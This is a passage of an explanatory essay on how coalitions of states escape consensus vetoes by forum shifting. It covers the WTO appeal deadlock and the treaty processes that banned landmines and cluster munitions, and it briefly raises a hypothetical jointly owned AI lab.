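# How groups of states get around a blocked consensus body, and whether a joint AI lab would split the same way

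## What is forum shifting, and why does a consensus rule invite it?

Forum shifting is the practice of moving a negotiation or other task out of an international body where one state can block it and into another body, existing or new, where that state cannot. It is mostly a response to the consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no member formally objects. Groups of states have used it to ban landmines and cluster munitions, regulate the arms trade and preserve a form of appeal in trade disputes. An AI laboratory owned and run jointly by several states, which does not yet exist, would face the same problem. Its founders would have to decide whether one member could block the others, and if it could, the others would have to decide whether to stay.

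At a meeting of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Dispute Settlement Body on 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed that they start choosing judges for the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, which has been out of action since 2019. This was the group's 102nd such proposal, according to the WTO's summary of the meeting, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States declined to support it, repeating its complaint that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations beyond those in the WTO agreements. More than 25 members then spoke in favour, but the vacancies stayed open because Article 2.4 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules requires the Dispute Settlement Body to take such decisions by consensus.

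### Consensus, unanimity and majority voting

In these bodies, "consensus" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) gives the WTO's definition: members have decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. Silence therefore counts as assent, and an absent member cannot block. Unanimity is stricter, since every member has to vote in favour. Under majority voting, a proposal passes once a fixed share of the votes, commonly half or two-thirds, supports it. A blocker is a state or small group of states whose objection stops a decision under a consensus rule.

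A document can meet one of the two stricter standards and not the other. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), an account by two officials of the UN's disarmament office, describes a 2018 conference on the illicit trade in small arms whose members voted 98 to 0 for the final document. It was still not a consensus document in the strict sense, because two states had objected to paragraphs on ammunition and the conference had voted on those separately. A state can also let a document pass by consensus while objecting to parts of it. In July 2025 the United States did this with the final report of a UN working group on digital security, then announced that it dissociated itself from four paragraphs. Dissociation lets a state put its objection on record without blocking the text. It also allows each state to pick the parts it likes, which is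 why Ebo and Prizeman worry about an "à la carte" approach.

States accept a rule that lets any one of them block all the others because it protects them from the majority. Disarmament bears directly on national security, and few governments will discuss their own weapons where their rivals can outvote them. Ebo and Prizeman credit the rule with drawing militarily significant states into talks on conventional weapons, including states that doubt the need for any new rules. Another argument for consensus is that an agreement needs the compliance of the states it is meant to constrain. This argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, since an agreement that the nuclear powers reject will not get their warheads dismantled. It is weaker for rules on how armies may fight, which many states can usefully adopt before every state agrees.

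Consensus also protects weaker states. In the WTO's current debate on reform, Naidu counts the African Group, the group of least developed countries and India among those who defend the rule as it stands. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom want it loosened so that a few members can no longer keep new agreements among willing states out of the WTO's rulebook. Few states are for or against consensus in general. The United States, for example, uses the rule to stop the appointment of judges but objects when others use it against agreements it favours.

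The obvious drawback of a consensus rule is deadlock, but there are less visible ones. Negotiators who need everyone's assent tend to settle on the weakest text that nobody will oppose. The rule also hides who opposes what, because several governments may share an objection and leave one delegation to voice it, so opposition looks more isolated than it is. Sometimes the public does not learn even that delegation's name. When the conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty collapsed in May 2026, the third such failure in a row, its chairman did not say who had blocked the final document, as AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported.

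### Four bodies and how they decide

The Conference on Disarmament is a Geneva body of 65 states that negotiates arms treaties. Rule 18 of its current rules of procedure requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus" (Conference on Disarmament, 2003). The rule applies to procedure as well as substance. As the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?* points out, this gives every member a de facto veto over the yearly programme of work, and the members have been unable to agree on one. Some want to begin with a treaty on fissile material (the explosive core of a nuclear weapon), others with a general ban on nuclear weapons or with guarantees to states that have none. The Conference has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

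The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty whose members meet to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The treaty has 128 members, and any one of them can block a proposal (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026).

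In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote. Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, important questions need two-thirds of those present and voting, and other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly's members often agree without voting, but its disarmament committee votes frequently. Ebo and Prizeman found that at a recent session it voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted. One state's objection there counts only as one vote against the proposal. However, Assembly resolutions are generally only recommendations, so passing one usually doesn't oblige any state to act.

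The WTO is unusual because its 166 members could vote on many matters but do not. Its founding agreement continues the older practice of consensus and provides for a vote where consensus fails. According to *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005), the 1947 trade agreement from which the WTO grew spoke only of voting and never used the word "consensus", so the practice came before the legal text. Some decisions, such as appointing appeal judges or adding a new agreement among some of the members to the WTO's rulebook, require consensus with no option to vote. Parties to the non-proliferation treaty are also reluctant to vote at its review conferences. The rules allow a two-thirds vote after a 48-hour delay, but the parties have never used it to adopt a decision, because most of them think a divided outcome would carry little political weight.

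### Why the blocked states cannot simply change the rule

A frustrated majority usually can't reform the consensus rule instead of leaving the forum, because the blocker can veto the reform as well. The Conference on Disarmament makes all its decisions by consensus, including decisions to amend its rules. At the WTO, Naidu shows, an amendment to the consensus rule takes effect only when every member has accepted it. Two-thirds of the members could vote to send such an amendment to governments, but a single government could then block it indefinitely by withholding its acceptance.

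A state that can block a decision inside a consensus body cannot stop other states from concluding a treaty among themselves outside it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties work, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not consented to it. The states that leave can therefore write the text they want, but they cannot impose it on the state that blocked them.

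In a consensus body, a single state can block a treaty's adoption, the step that fixes its text. Forum shifting removes that veto, but its gains are limited because states remain free not to join the treaty. The treaty enters into force, or becomes binding, once the number of states its text requires have ratified it, meaning that they have formally agreed to be bound. It then binds only the states that have joined, called states parties.

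The nuclear test ban shows that changing forums can get a treaty adopted without bringing it into force. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the treaty but could not adopt it by consensus, so in 1996 Australia took the text to the General Assembly, where states adopted it by vote, with India voting against. But the negotiators had written into the treaty that it would enter into force only after 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. The Assembly could outvote India on the text, but this clause gave each of the 44 a veto over entry into force. India and several others on the list have not ratified the treaty, and it is still not in force.

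A state may block a treaty even though it could simply decline to join. One reason is that diplomats treat wording agreed by consensus as settled and reuse it, so a state that accepts a phrase will face it again in later talks. Another is that a treaty can affect states outside it through their allies, so a nuclear power that stays out of a ban on nuclear weapons still has to care whether its allies join. When 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, the Netherlands cast the only vote against, in part because it judged the text incompatible with its obligations to NATO.

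### The ways out

John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos, in *Global Business Regulation* (2000), used "forum shifting" to mean moving an agenda from one organisation to another, abandoning an organisation, or pursuing the same agenda in several at once. Laurence Helfer's related term, "regime shifting" (2004), describes states trying to change existing rules by moving lawmaking to a different field of international law, as developing countries did when they took patent disputes from trade bodies to health and biodiversity bodies. Forum shopping is the narrower practice of a litigant choosing whichever available court seems most likely to rule in its favour. The cases that follow are forum shifts made to escape a veto. The states that go ahead together are a "coalition of the willing". The phrase is best known from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but here it means only states that negotiate together,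 not a military alliance.

The smallest change such a coalition can make is to keep the blocked body and replace only the part that has failed. The WTO's dispute settlement rules allow two members in a dispute to agree on arbitration, and some members have used that provision to set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), a substitute for the missing appeal court. Members that haven't joined don't have to approve it. But this method works only if existing law contains such a provision, and sometimes it doesn't.

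Digital trade is an example. Since 1998 WTO members had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads and films. That agreement lapsed on 30 March 2026, when they failed to reach consensus on it at a ministerial conference in Cameroon, as Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reported. A smaller group already had its own electronic commerce agreement, which banned such duties. The WTO's founding treaty has an annex for agreements that bind only the members that accept them, but adding one requires the consent of every member, including those it would not bind. By February 2025, one member had repeatedly blocked a separate agreement on investment, later with the support of South Africa and Türkiye. That month, several members blocked a request by 66 others to add the electronic commerce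 agreement, as Van den Bossche recounts in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*. By May 2026, 60 members had settled for an arrangement among themselves. Naidu explains that an agreement outside the WTO needs nobody else's consent, and that the consensus requirement returns only if its members later want to bring it into the WTO.

States can also take a blocked text to a larger body that votes, such as the UN General Assembly. They did this with the test ban, though both Australia and Russia insisted at the time that it must set no precedent. In 2013 supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did much the same after three states had blocked their text. The Assembly can also take over a subject before any text exists. Disarmament Insight (2012), a blog on disarmament diplomacy, noted that the Assembly's disarmament committee had just approved three initiatives to handle items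 from the Conference on Disarmament's agenda elsewhere. It saw good reasons for the consensus rule but argued that the states keenest to preserve the rule were eroding it, because their use of it was driving work out of the Conference. A vote can give a text the backing of many states and the UN's name, but the coalition must still win over a majority of the whole membership, including many governments that had no part in the dispute.

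The most complete break is a separate treaty conference called by one or a few governments, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions after talks in the CCW had disappointed them. The organisers choose the subject, the timetable and the rules. The legal default also favours them, because under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention an international conference adopts a treaty text by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The Conference on Disarmament's defenders have long argued that without a standing body, states would have to assemble a new forum for every treaty. That argument has been much weaker since the landmine and cluster munition treaties. *The Conference on Disarmament* (2023), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says that convening a forum each time is "not a big deal". But a new conference cannot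 make the states that stayed behind attend, and for some weapons those states own most of the stock.

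## How did states take the landmine ban out of the consensus talks?

Anti-personnel mines are small explosives that go off when a person steps on them or comes near, and many stay dangerous long after a war ends. In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, US President Bill Clinton (1997) said the mines killed or maimed more than 25,000 people each year. He was explaining why the United States would not sign a ban treaty that some 90 governments had just finished negotiating in Oslo. Those governments had gone from a first call for a treaty to an agreed text in less than a year, working outside both the CCW and the Conference on Disarmament in a series of meetings that became the Ottawa process.

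### Why the two existing bodies failed

The CCW's Protocol II already set rules on mines, and the convention's members held a conference in 1995 and 1996 to review them. By the time it closed on 3 May 1996, more than 40 states supported a total ban, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998). But Russia and China, the leading producers, were also CCW members and would not accept a total ban, and the consensus rule allowed either of them to block it.

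The conference settled for Amended Protocol II, which extended the rules to civil wars, prohibited mines that detectors cannot find, and required mines scattered from a distance to destroy or deactivate themselves. The protocol covered only mines "primarily designed" to explode near a person, and critics feared that a state could keep a mine by claiming it had some other main purpose. Armies could still use the remaining types if they followed the rules. Naidoo and McMillin (1997), in *Towards Ottawa*, doubted that armies would follow them. They cited an ICRC study of 26 conflicts that had found few cases in which armies used these mines lawfully, and argued that rules for using mines made the weapon more legitimate.

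The United States wanted to negotiate a ban in the Conference on Disarmament because Russia and China were members and because it hoped to win an exception for its mines in Korea. On 14 February 1997 the 61-member Conference adopted an agenda that did not mention a ban. *111 States Consider Draft Treaty Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines* (Walkling, 1997) reported that France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several others had backed the American request, while many non-aligned states opposed it. Some developing countries regarded mines as "the poor man's weapons", in the words of the US ambassador. Non-aligned states also argued that a ban was a humanitarian matter and did not belong in an arms control body. In August the coordinator on landmines said the Conference would wait for the outcome of the Canadian-led talks.

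This second deadlock suited Canada. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) cites sources close to the Canadian government as saying that Canada wanted mines kept out of the Conference on Disarmament until the ban text was ready, although its public statements there supported taking them up. The consensus rule had driven the pro-ban states out of the CCW, but it also stopped the United States from opening rival negotiations in the Conference.

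### A deadline before a text

As the CCW conference ended, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of pro-ban states later that year. Fifty states, including the United States, came to Ottawa on 3 October 1996 as full participants, and 24 more came as observers. To take part fully, a government had to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban (Human Rights Watch, *An Agenda for Action*, 2022).

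On the last day Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, ended his speech by inviting every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The governments attending had not expected this. Only about 50 had publicly supported a worldwide ban, and many diplomats thought Amended Protocol II was the strictest agreement they could get. But the ICRC's president, the UN Secretary-General and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations founded in 1992, backed the call at once. A year later, in a speech published by the Acronym Institute, Axworthy admitted that he had been unsure of the result but thought it "a risk worth taking".

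Axworthy had set the deadline for signing before anyone had circulated a draft. In the CCW, a government that disliked a proposal could keep talking, since the talks would continue the following year. Under Axworthy's deadline, a government that held out for more time risked the others signing without it.

In December 1996 the UN General Assembly urged states to pursue a legally binding ban "as soon as possible". The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention* gives the vote as 155 to none with ten abstentions; other accounts give 156 or 157 in favour. Canada and the United States had proposed the resolution together. Its call for a ban did not specify where states should negotiate one, so each country could treat it as support for the forum it preferred.

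### The core group's work

A small core group of states ran the process between the large meetings. It included Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland, and it worked with Germany. Austria wrote the drafts, and Germany, Belgium and Norway hosted meetings. The members came from several regions, which helped them recruit their neighbours. At a May 1997 conference in Kempton Park, South Africa, most of the African participants supported the process.

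Austria circulated its first draft within weeks of Axworthy's speech, and 111 governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997. It gave states one year to destroy their stockpiles and five to clear mines already in the ground. Almost all the participants thought one year was too short for stockpiles, and governments with severe mine problems could not have cleared their land in five. Over the following months, the negotiators raised the stockpile limit to four years. They also accepted the ICRC's idea of a firm ten-year limit for clearance, with states allowed to apply for more time. A badly mined country could then join without expecting to break the treaty. Austria also removed the word "primarily" from the definition, as the ICRC and the Campaign had asked.

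Verification was harder to settle. Germany hosted a meeting of 121 states in Bonn in April to discuss only this issue. Germany wanted something close to the inspections in arms control treaties, while Mexico at first opposed any verification. The ICRC advised governments not to let the question delay the ban, since states had largely respected earlier weapons bans that had no verification rules. The compromise was fairly mild. Each state party reports every year on its own mines and stockpiles. If another party doubts a state's compliance, a meeting of the parties can vote by simple majority to send a fact-finding mission, which that state must admit.

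In June the process moved to Brussels, where governments had to commit themselves by signing a declaration. It set out the main elements of a ban, sent the Austrian draft to Oslo as the basis for negotiation, and repeated the aim of signing a treaty by the end of the year. The declaration got 97 signatures, and the organisers had decided that 45 would make it credible, according to the report in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 9 July 1997 addressed to the Secretariat* (1997). Only states that had endorsed the declaration could vote at Oslo, but others could attend as observers.

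This admission rule was the clearest break with the CCW, whose members included the ban's strongest opponents. Critics could say that the organisers had gathered states that already agreed and, in many cases, had little to give up. Nearly three-quarters of the expected signatories had no mine problem of their own, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. But the expected signatories also included Angola, Cambodia, Mozambique and Bosnia and Herzegovina, which were among the worst affected. The rule also let states join later, as Australia did when it signed the declaration in August, after the Brussels conference.

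The Campaign and the ICRC attended the Oslo talks as observers, so they could argue but not vote. Some of the Campaign's allies, however, sat on government delegations. At least four delegations, those of Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands, included someone from a non-governmental organisation, and some of these people negotiated the article on aid to mine victims for their governments. One US negotiator reportedly complained that the talks were "a free for all". Human Rights Watch, a member of the Campaign, credits the lobbying with helping to defeat the American proposals, though the balance of votes among governments probably mattered more.

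### What the United States asked for

The Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997 with 90 participating states and 32 observers. Jacob Selebi, South Africa's ambassador in Geneva, chaired it. The rules followed those used to negotiate the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions and called for a two-thirds vote if consensus proved impossible. Velin found that the conference never voted. Selebi and the chairs of the smaller working groups could judge where the majority lay and move on, and any delegation that disagreed knew roughly how a vote would go.

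The two-thirds rule still allowed blocking, but it changed who could block and what happened when they did. Leklem explained in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* that any change to the Austrian draft needed the support of two-thirds of the participants. If all 90 voted, 31 could defeat an amendment. About a third of the participants were African states, and they held together against exceptions. When participants at Oslo failed to agree on an amendment, the ban stayed as Austria had drafted it, whereas a failure to agree in the CCW had left mines legal.

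The United States had decided on 18 August to take part, after failing to get a ban onto the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament. It attended as a full participant, so the admission rule did not exclude every government that wanted a weaker text. The table compares the main US demands with the final treaty.

| Subject | What the United States wanted | What the treaty provides |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | An exception for mines supporting the UN command there | No exception for any region |
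| Delay | Entry into force only after most producers and users had ratified, or a nine-year deferral of some obligations | Entry into force after any 40 ratifications, with no general deferral |
| Mixed mine systems | A definition allowing anti-personnel mines "near" an anti-tank mine to count as its protection | Protection only by a device that is part of, linked to, attached to or placed under the mine |
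| Withdrawal | A right to leave if attacked | Six months' notice, and no exit until any armed conflict the state is then fighting has ended |

Clinton's case rested mostly on Korea, where 37,000 American soldiers faced a North Korean army of one million that was 27 miles from Seoul. He said that the mines along the border would slow any invasion and lay in marked areas where no civilians lived. Other delegations could refuse the exception without disputing this, because allowing it for one dangerous border would have invited requests for others. Venezuela already wanted to keep the right to use mines when its security was seriously threatened. The United States eventually dropped the Korean exception and asked for a nine-year deferral, during which it could have kept its mines there.

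Negotiators were discussing a two-year phase-in period, according to The Independent. The treaty already gave each state ten years to clear mines in the ground, so The Spokesman-Review, an American newspaper, calculated that the US proposal could have delayed full compliance by as much as 19 years. Jean Chrétien, Canada's prime minister, called Clinton late one night to discuss dropping every American demand except a long deferral. The Campaign and the strictest pro-ban governments denounced the idea. Delegates also considered a transition period open to any state, but dropped it when the United States indicated that the version on offer would not be enough for it to join early.

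The dispute over mixed systems concerned three American weapons that scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together, so that the anti-personnel mines stop soldiers from clearing the others. The treaty permits anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine. The United States proposed extending this definition to anything "near" the mine, which would have covered its anti-personnel mines. One negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Clinton complained that the treaty allowed other countries' anti-tank systems but not his own. His complaint had some merit, since the American mines destroyed themselves after a short time and the treaty does not require this of the anti-tank mines it permits. But a separate anti-personnel mine can kill anyone who walks past, while an anti-handling device threatens someone who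 disturbs the mine it is attached to.

The demand for a right to withdraw was the hardest to reconcile with the treaty's purpose. Armies lay mines in wartime, so if a state could leave the ban when attacked, the ban would lapse just when the state wanted to use mines. The negotiators instead chose a clause that kept a state bound by the ban until its war was over.

At midday on 16 September the United States asked for a 24-hour suspension to look for support, and the conference agreed. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some of its requests, but that left it well short of the two-thirds it needed. The next day the head of the US delegation, Eric Newsom, said he had failed to win support (RFE/RL, 1997). The delegation withdrew its proposals instead of forcing a vote it was going to lose. The conference then agreed on the text and formally adopted it on 18 September.

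### What the refusal gained and cost

The main gain was a treaty with no exceptions for particular countries or types of anti-personnel mine. States cannot use reservations to exclude or change particular obligations when they join. Axworthy said that the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation. Many of them also doubted that concessions to the United States would bring in the other large producers. Delegates at Oslo told Velin that Russia and China would not sign an unambiguous ban for the foreseeable future.

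The treaty went ahead without the United States, which might have been persuaded to join. It was the leading donor for mine clearance, and its planned spending of $68 million for the following year was, by Clinton's account, almost as much as the rest of the world's combined. Despite refusing the treaty, he proposed to increase this support by about a quarter. He also ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives that would let it stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003, and to have alternatives for Korea ready by 2006. Washington promised some of what the treaty would have required, but only as national policy, which a later president could change.

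It is also unclear how much the treaty's supporters would have gained by conceding to the United States at Oslo. A concession would certainly have weakened the text, but even if Clinton had then signed, the United States would not have been bound without the Senate's consent. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty, which he had signed three years earlier.

A broader objection was that the text also kept out Russia, China and India. A senior source told Velin that the text's definitions and loose verification set a bad precedent and amounted to telling other states "to go away". US officials pointed out that more than half the members of the Conference on Disarmament had not committed to signing, and that these countries accounted for at least half of past worldwide activity with anti-personnel mines. Australia had worried earlier in the process that the treaty might become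 a "permanent partial solution".

The ICRC answered with two historical examples. Some states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas, and two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, yet most states came to observe both rules. These examples support starting with a clear rule and a limited membership, but they do not show that the states outside will follow. A government facing a large enemy army might still keep its mines. The coalition accepted that risk. A text that satisfied the United States might have covered more of the world's mines on paper, but it would have allowed some of them to stay in use for years.

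### How forty ratifications denied every state a veto

The treaty opened for signature in Ottawa on 3 December 1997, within Axworthy's deadline. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017) lists 122 states as signing there, while Maslen and Herby give 121. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified at the same ceremony. Under Article 17, the treaty would become binding about six months after the fortieth ratification. That ratification came in September 1998, and the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999.

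The threshold of 40 ratifications was a compromise. The ICRC pointed out that the 1949 Geneva Conventions had needed only two, and argued that even a few states parties would do some good and encourage others to join. Some governments wanted more than 40 because they saw a security risk in giving up mines while many others kept them.

The treaty would enter into force once any 40 states ratified it. Letting any state count mattered more than the number, because no government could then block the treaty by staying out, however many mines it owned. Of the 122 states that signed at Ottawa, 82 could have failed to ratify and the treaty would still have entered into force. Naidoo and McMillin described the process as "open to all, but hostage to no-one".

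The American proposal to delay the treaty until a majority of mine producers and users had ratified it was less extreme than the test ban's requirement that 44 named states ratify, because no single country could have blocked the treaty. But the producers and users that opposed the ban could have blocked it together by not ratifying. The coalition had gone outside the CCW to escape its consensus rule, and the proposal would have given many of the same states a collective veto over entry into force.

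The treaty has a similar rule for amendments. Two-thirds of the states parties present and voting can adopt an amendment, which takes effect once a majority of all the parties have accepted it, and only for those that have. A single state therefore cannot block an amendment. When they ratified, states could also declare that they would apply the core prohibitions immediately, without waiting for the fortieth ratification. Mauritius and Switzerland had both done so by the spring of 1998.

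Requiring only a set number of ratifications also has a drawback, since a treaty can take effect without the states whose weapons matter most. The mine ban entered into force without the United States, Russia, China or India.

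## How did the cluster munitions talks reuse the landmine method?

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets and artillery shells that scatter smaller explosives, or submunitions, over a wide area. Some submunitions fail to explode when they land and can kill people who disturb them years later. The states that wanted to ban them followed the landmine method. When talks in the CCW failed, one government invited willing states to its capital, they set a deadline, and only governments that endorsed their aim could vote on the text. But the CCW kept working on cluster munitions, and many of the United States' closest allies joined the new talks and bargained over the terms.

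### Why Norway left the CCW

In July and August 2006 Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon, most heavily in the last days of its war with Hezbollah. Soon afterwards the UN's mine clearance director there showed CCW delegates slides of unexploded submunitions in village centres, trees and homes. According to Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), governments that had hoped for more reliable weapons began to doubt that better technology would be enough. Borrie attended many of the meetings as a UNIDIR researcher, and Norway funded his book.

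Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed that the CCW's November review conference agree to negotiate a binding instrument on cluster munitions. Norway did not co-sponsor it because it did not want to tie itself to a CCW process. By the final day 25 states, fewer than a quarter of the members, had backed a declaration calling for an agreement. According to Fox News' *Norway Leads Move to Ban Cluster Bombs Despite Objections of U.S*, campaign groups listed Australia, Britain, China, India, Japan, Pakistan, Russia and the United States as rejecting negotiations.

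Britain then offered a weaker mandate, worked out with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. It provided only for another expert meeting on how existing law applied to such weapons. The pro-ban states had considered withholding consensus from any outcome that lacked a proper mandate, but they let the British text through. According to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, Mexico said it did not want to block consensus "as done by some delegations" and put its dissatisfaction on record instead. The pro-ban states had little need to block, since Norway was already planning another forum.

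As the conference ended, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that his government would host a meeting in Oslo to start a process towards a ban. The head of the US delegation said that going outside was "not healthy for the CCW". The British, who had put their compromise together in less than five days, were also annoyed.

### A coalition with reluctant members

The organisers had hoped for about 30 governments at the Oslo conference in February 2007, and 49 came. Norway does not seem to have sent the United States a formal invitation. But it wanted Britain there, even though Britain had used cluster munitions in Kosovo and Iraq, because British participation would reassure other NATO members.

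Forty-six states endorsed the Oslo Declaration, which committed them to conclude by 2008 a treaty banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Japan, Poland and Romania did not endorse it. Governments that wanted a total ban could accept this wording, and so could those that expected to keep their newer models. Norway also added a line about continuing to work "in all relevant fora" so that governments would not have to choose between the Oslo process and the CCW, according to Arms Control Today.

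Many governments took part in both the Oslo process and the CCW talks, and the Oslo process put pressure on the CCW. In June 2007 the United States backed CCW negotiations on cluster munitions, while still opposing a ban. *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, by the British campaign group Article 36, describes this as a reaction to the Oslo process. That November the CCW agreed to "negotiate a proposal". A delegate quoted in Human Rights Watch's *CCW Only Oslo Process Can Deliver Cluster Bomb Ban* (2007) asked whether a marriage proposal would count. The Acronym Institute doubted that the CCW would have agreed even to this without the Oslo process. The continuing CCW talks also gave reluctant governments an alternative if the Oslo treaty turned out too strict.

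About 15 of these governments, mostly US allies, formed a loose group called the "like-minded". Denmark, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain were especially active. The group wanted to keep some modern weapons and to operate legally alongside American forces. Several members also wanted a transition period in which they could still use banned weapons.

They were soon outnumbered. Sixty-eight states came to the next conference, in Lima in May 2007, and 138 to the one in Vienna that December. Many of the newcomers were developing countries more worried about unexploded submunitions than about the weapon's military value. Before Vienna, the core group (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru) rewrote the draft definition to cover every munition that releases explosive submunitions, with three blank lines for exceptions. A government that wanted to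 keep a weapon now had to persuade the others to add an exception for it.

That became harder when delegates at the Vienna conference saw a study of the M-85, an Israeli-made submunition that destroys itself if it fails to explode on impact. Britain and others had argued that such weapons were reliable enough to keep. An independent bomb disposal expert, Norwegian People's Aid and Norway's defence research establishment had examined M-85s that Israel fired into Lebanon. About 10% had failed, ten times the 1% rate that their defenders cited. The field evidence came from a single war, and Norwegian People's Aid was campaigning for a ban. But Britain and Norway had regarded the M-85 as the best of its kind, so its failure rate also cast doubt on similar weapons.

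### The Wellington Declaration as an entry ticket

The like-minded states went to the next conference, in Wellington in February 2008, determined to negotiate definitions, joint operations and transition periods. Instead, the conference produced a declaration that made the core group's draft of 21 January the basis for the final negotiations in Dublin and put the other proposals in an attached compendium.

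Governments needed to subscribe to this declaration to get a vote in Dublin. Under Rule 1 in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008), Ireland invited subscribers as participants and could invite other states only as observers. Subscribers accepted the aim of concluding a ban in Dublin that May, so a government that wanted to block the treaty there would first have had to endorse that aim. They also accepted the core group's draft as the starting point, but they did not have to accept every article and could still propose amendments.

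The rule let states subscribe late, so a government's earlier position did not decide its status. Japan had declined the Oslo Declaration but had a vote at the Dublin talks. Egypt had endorsed the declaration but came only as an observer. Poland, Romania and Turkey were also observers.

The conference's rules called for general agreement where possible and a two-thirds vote otherwise. With 107 participants, an amendment could have needed as many as 72 votes. The like-minded states had only about 15, too few to pass an amendment or block the treaty. But they could refuse to join and keep their weapons, so the majority had a reason to bargain with them.

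### Two concessions to the allies

The first concession was in the definition. Article 2 covers conventional munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions only if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivation feature. The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells that each carry two submunitions designed to hit vehicles, remained legal.

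Supporters of this exception could point out that such shells do not blanket an area and leave at most a few unexploded submunitions. The exception also let France, Germany and Sweden join without giving up these weapons. The pro-ban side objected that the M-85's self-destruct mechanism had just performed badly in war, and that armies had little combat experience with the exempted shells.

American critics thought the line was unfair. Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* reported that a Pentagon official cited the two European shells as proof that the treaty did not ban all cluster munitions. The maker of the CBU-97, an American bomb that releases 40 target-seeking warheads, made a similar point. Two US senators called the treaty's criteria "arbitrary" and "unscientific" and preferred a maximum failure rate of 1%.

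Clinton had made much the same complaint about mixed mine systems in 1997. A weapon with ten submunitions is not much more dangerous than one with nine, but an inspector can count and weigh submunitions. A failure rate is harder to verify because it depends on test conditions, and the M-85 had failed far more often in Lebanon than its defenders claimed.

The exception was narrow, so the allies still had to give up a great deal. On 28 May Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would stop using all its cluster munitions, including the M-85. Germany had wanted ten more years for its more reliable models, but the treaty has no transition period.

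The second concession dealt with joint military operations. Article 1 forbids members to assist anyone in using cluster munitions. The allies worried that their soldiers could break the law by helping to plan an operation or calling for air support if American aircraft then dropped these weapons. Borrie mentions allegations that Washington encouraged this worry. To address it, Article 21 allows members to "engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might use cluster munitions.

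A member still may not make, stockpile, transfer or use the weapons itself, and it may not expressly ask for their use when it alone controls the choice of munition. Article 21 also requires each member to tell non-members about its obligations and make its best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions.

The main argument for Article 21 is that several NATO members would probably not have joined without it, and joining required them to destroy their own stocks within eight years. The landmine treaty has no similar article, so some allies declared their own interpretations when they ratified it, whereas Article 21 gives all members the same text.

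However, the clause weakens the ban on assistance. A member's officers could help run a campaign in which an ally uses cluster munitions. The clause bars a member from requesting their use only when it has exclusive control over the choice of weapon, and military partners often share decisions about targets and weapons. Governments and campaigners still disagree about whether a member may let an ally store or move cluster munitions on its territory. The coalition definitely gained from the allies that joined, because each had to give up its own cluster munitions. How much the coalition lost in exchange depends on whether the United States uses the weapons in a joint operation and how strictly its allies read the clause.

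The Dublin conference agreed on the text on 28 May and formally adopted it two days later without a vote. Its supporters included Lithuania, which has since withdrawn. The treaty entered into force in August 2010, after 30 states had ratified it. As with the landmine treaty, any states could make up the required number, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

### The weaker protocol of 2011

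The CCW talks continued after Dublin, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel were more willing to accept limits in the CCW. By November 2011 the CCW's review conference had a draft protocol that would ban cluster munitions made before 1980 and restrict newer ones. It would let states keep using newer weapons that failed its safety requirements until 12 years after they ratified.

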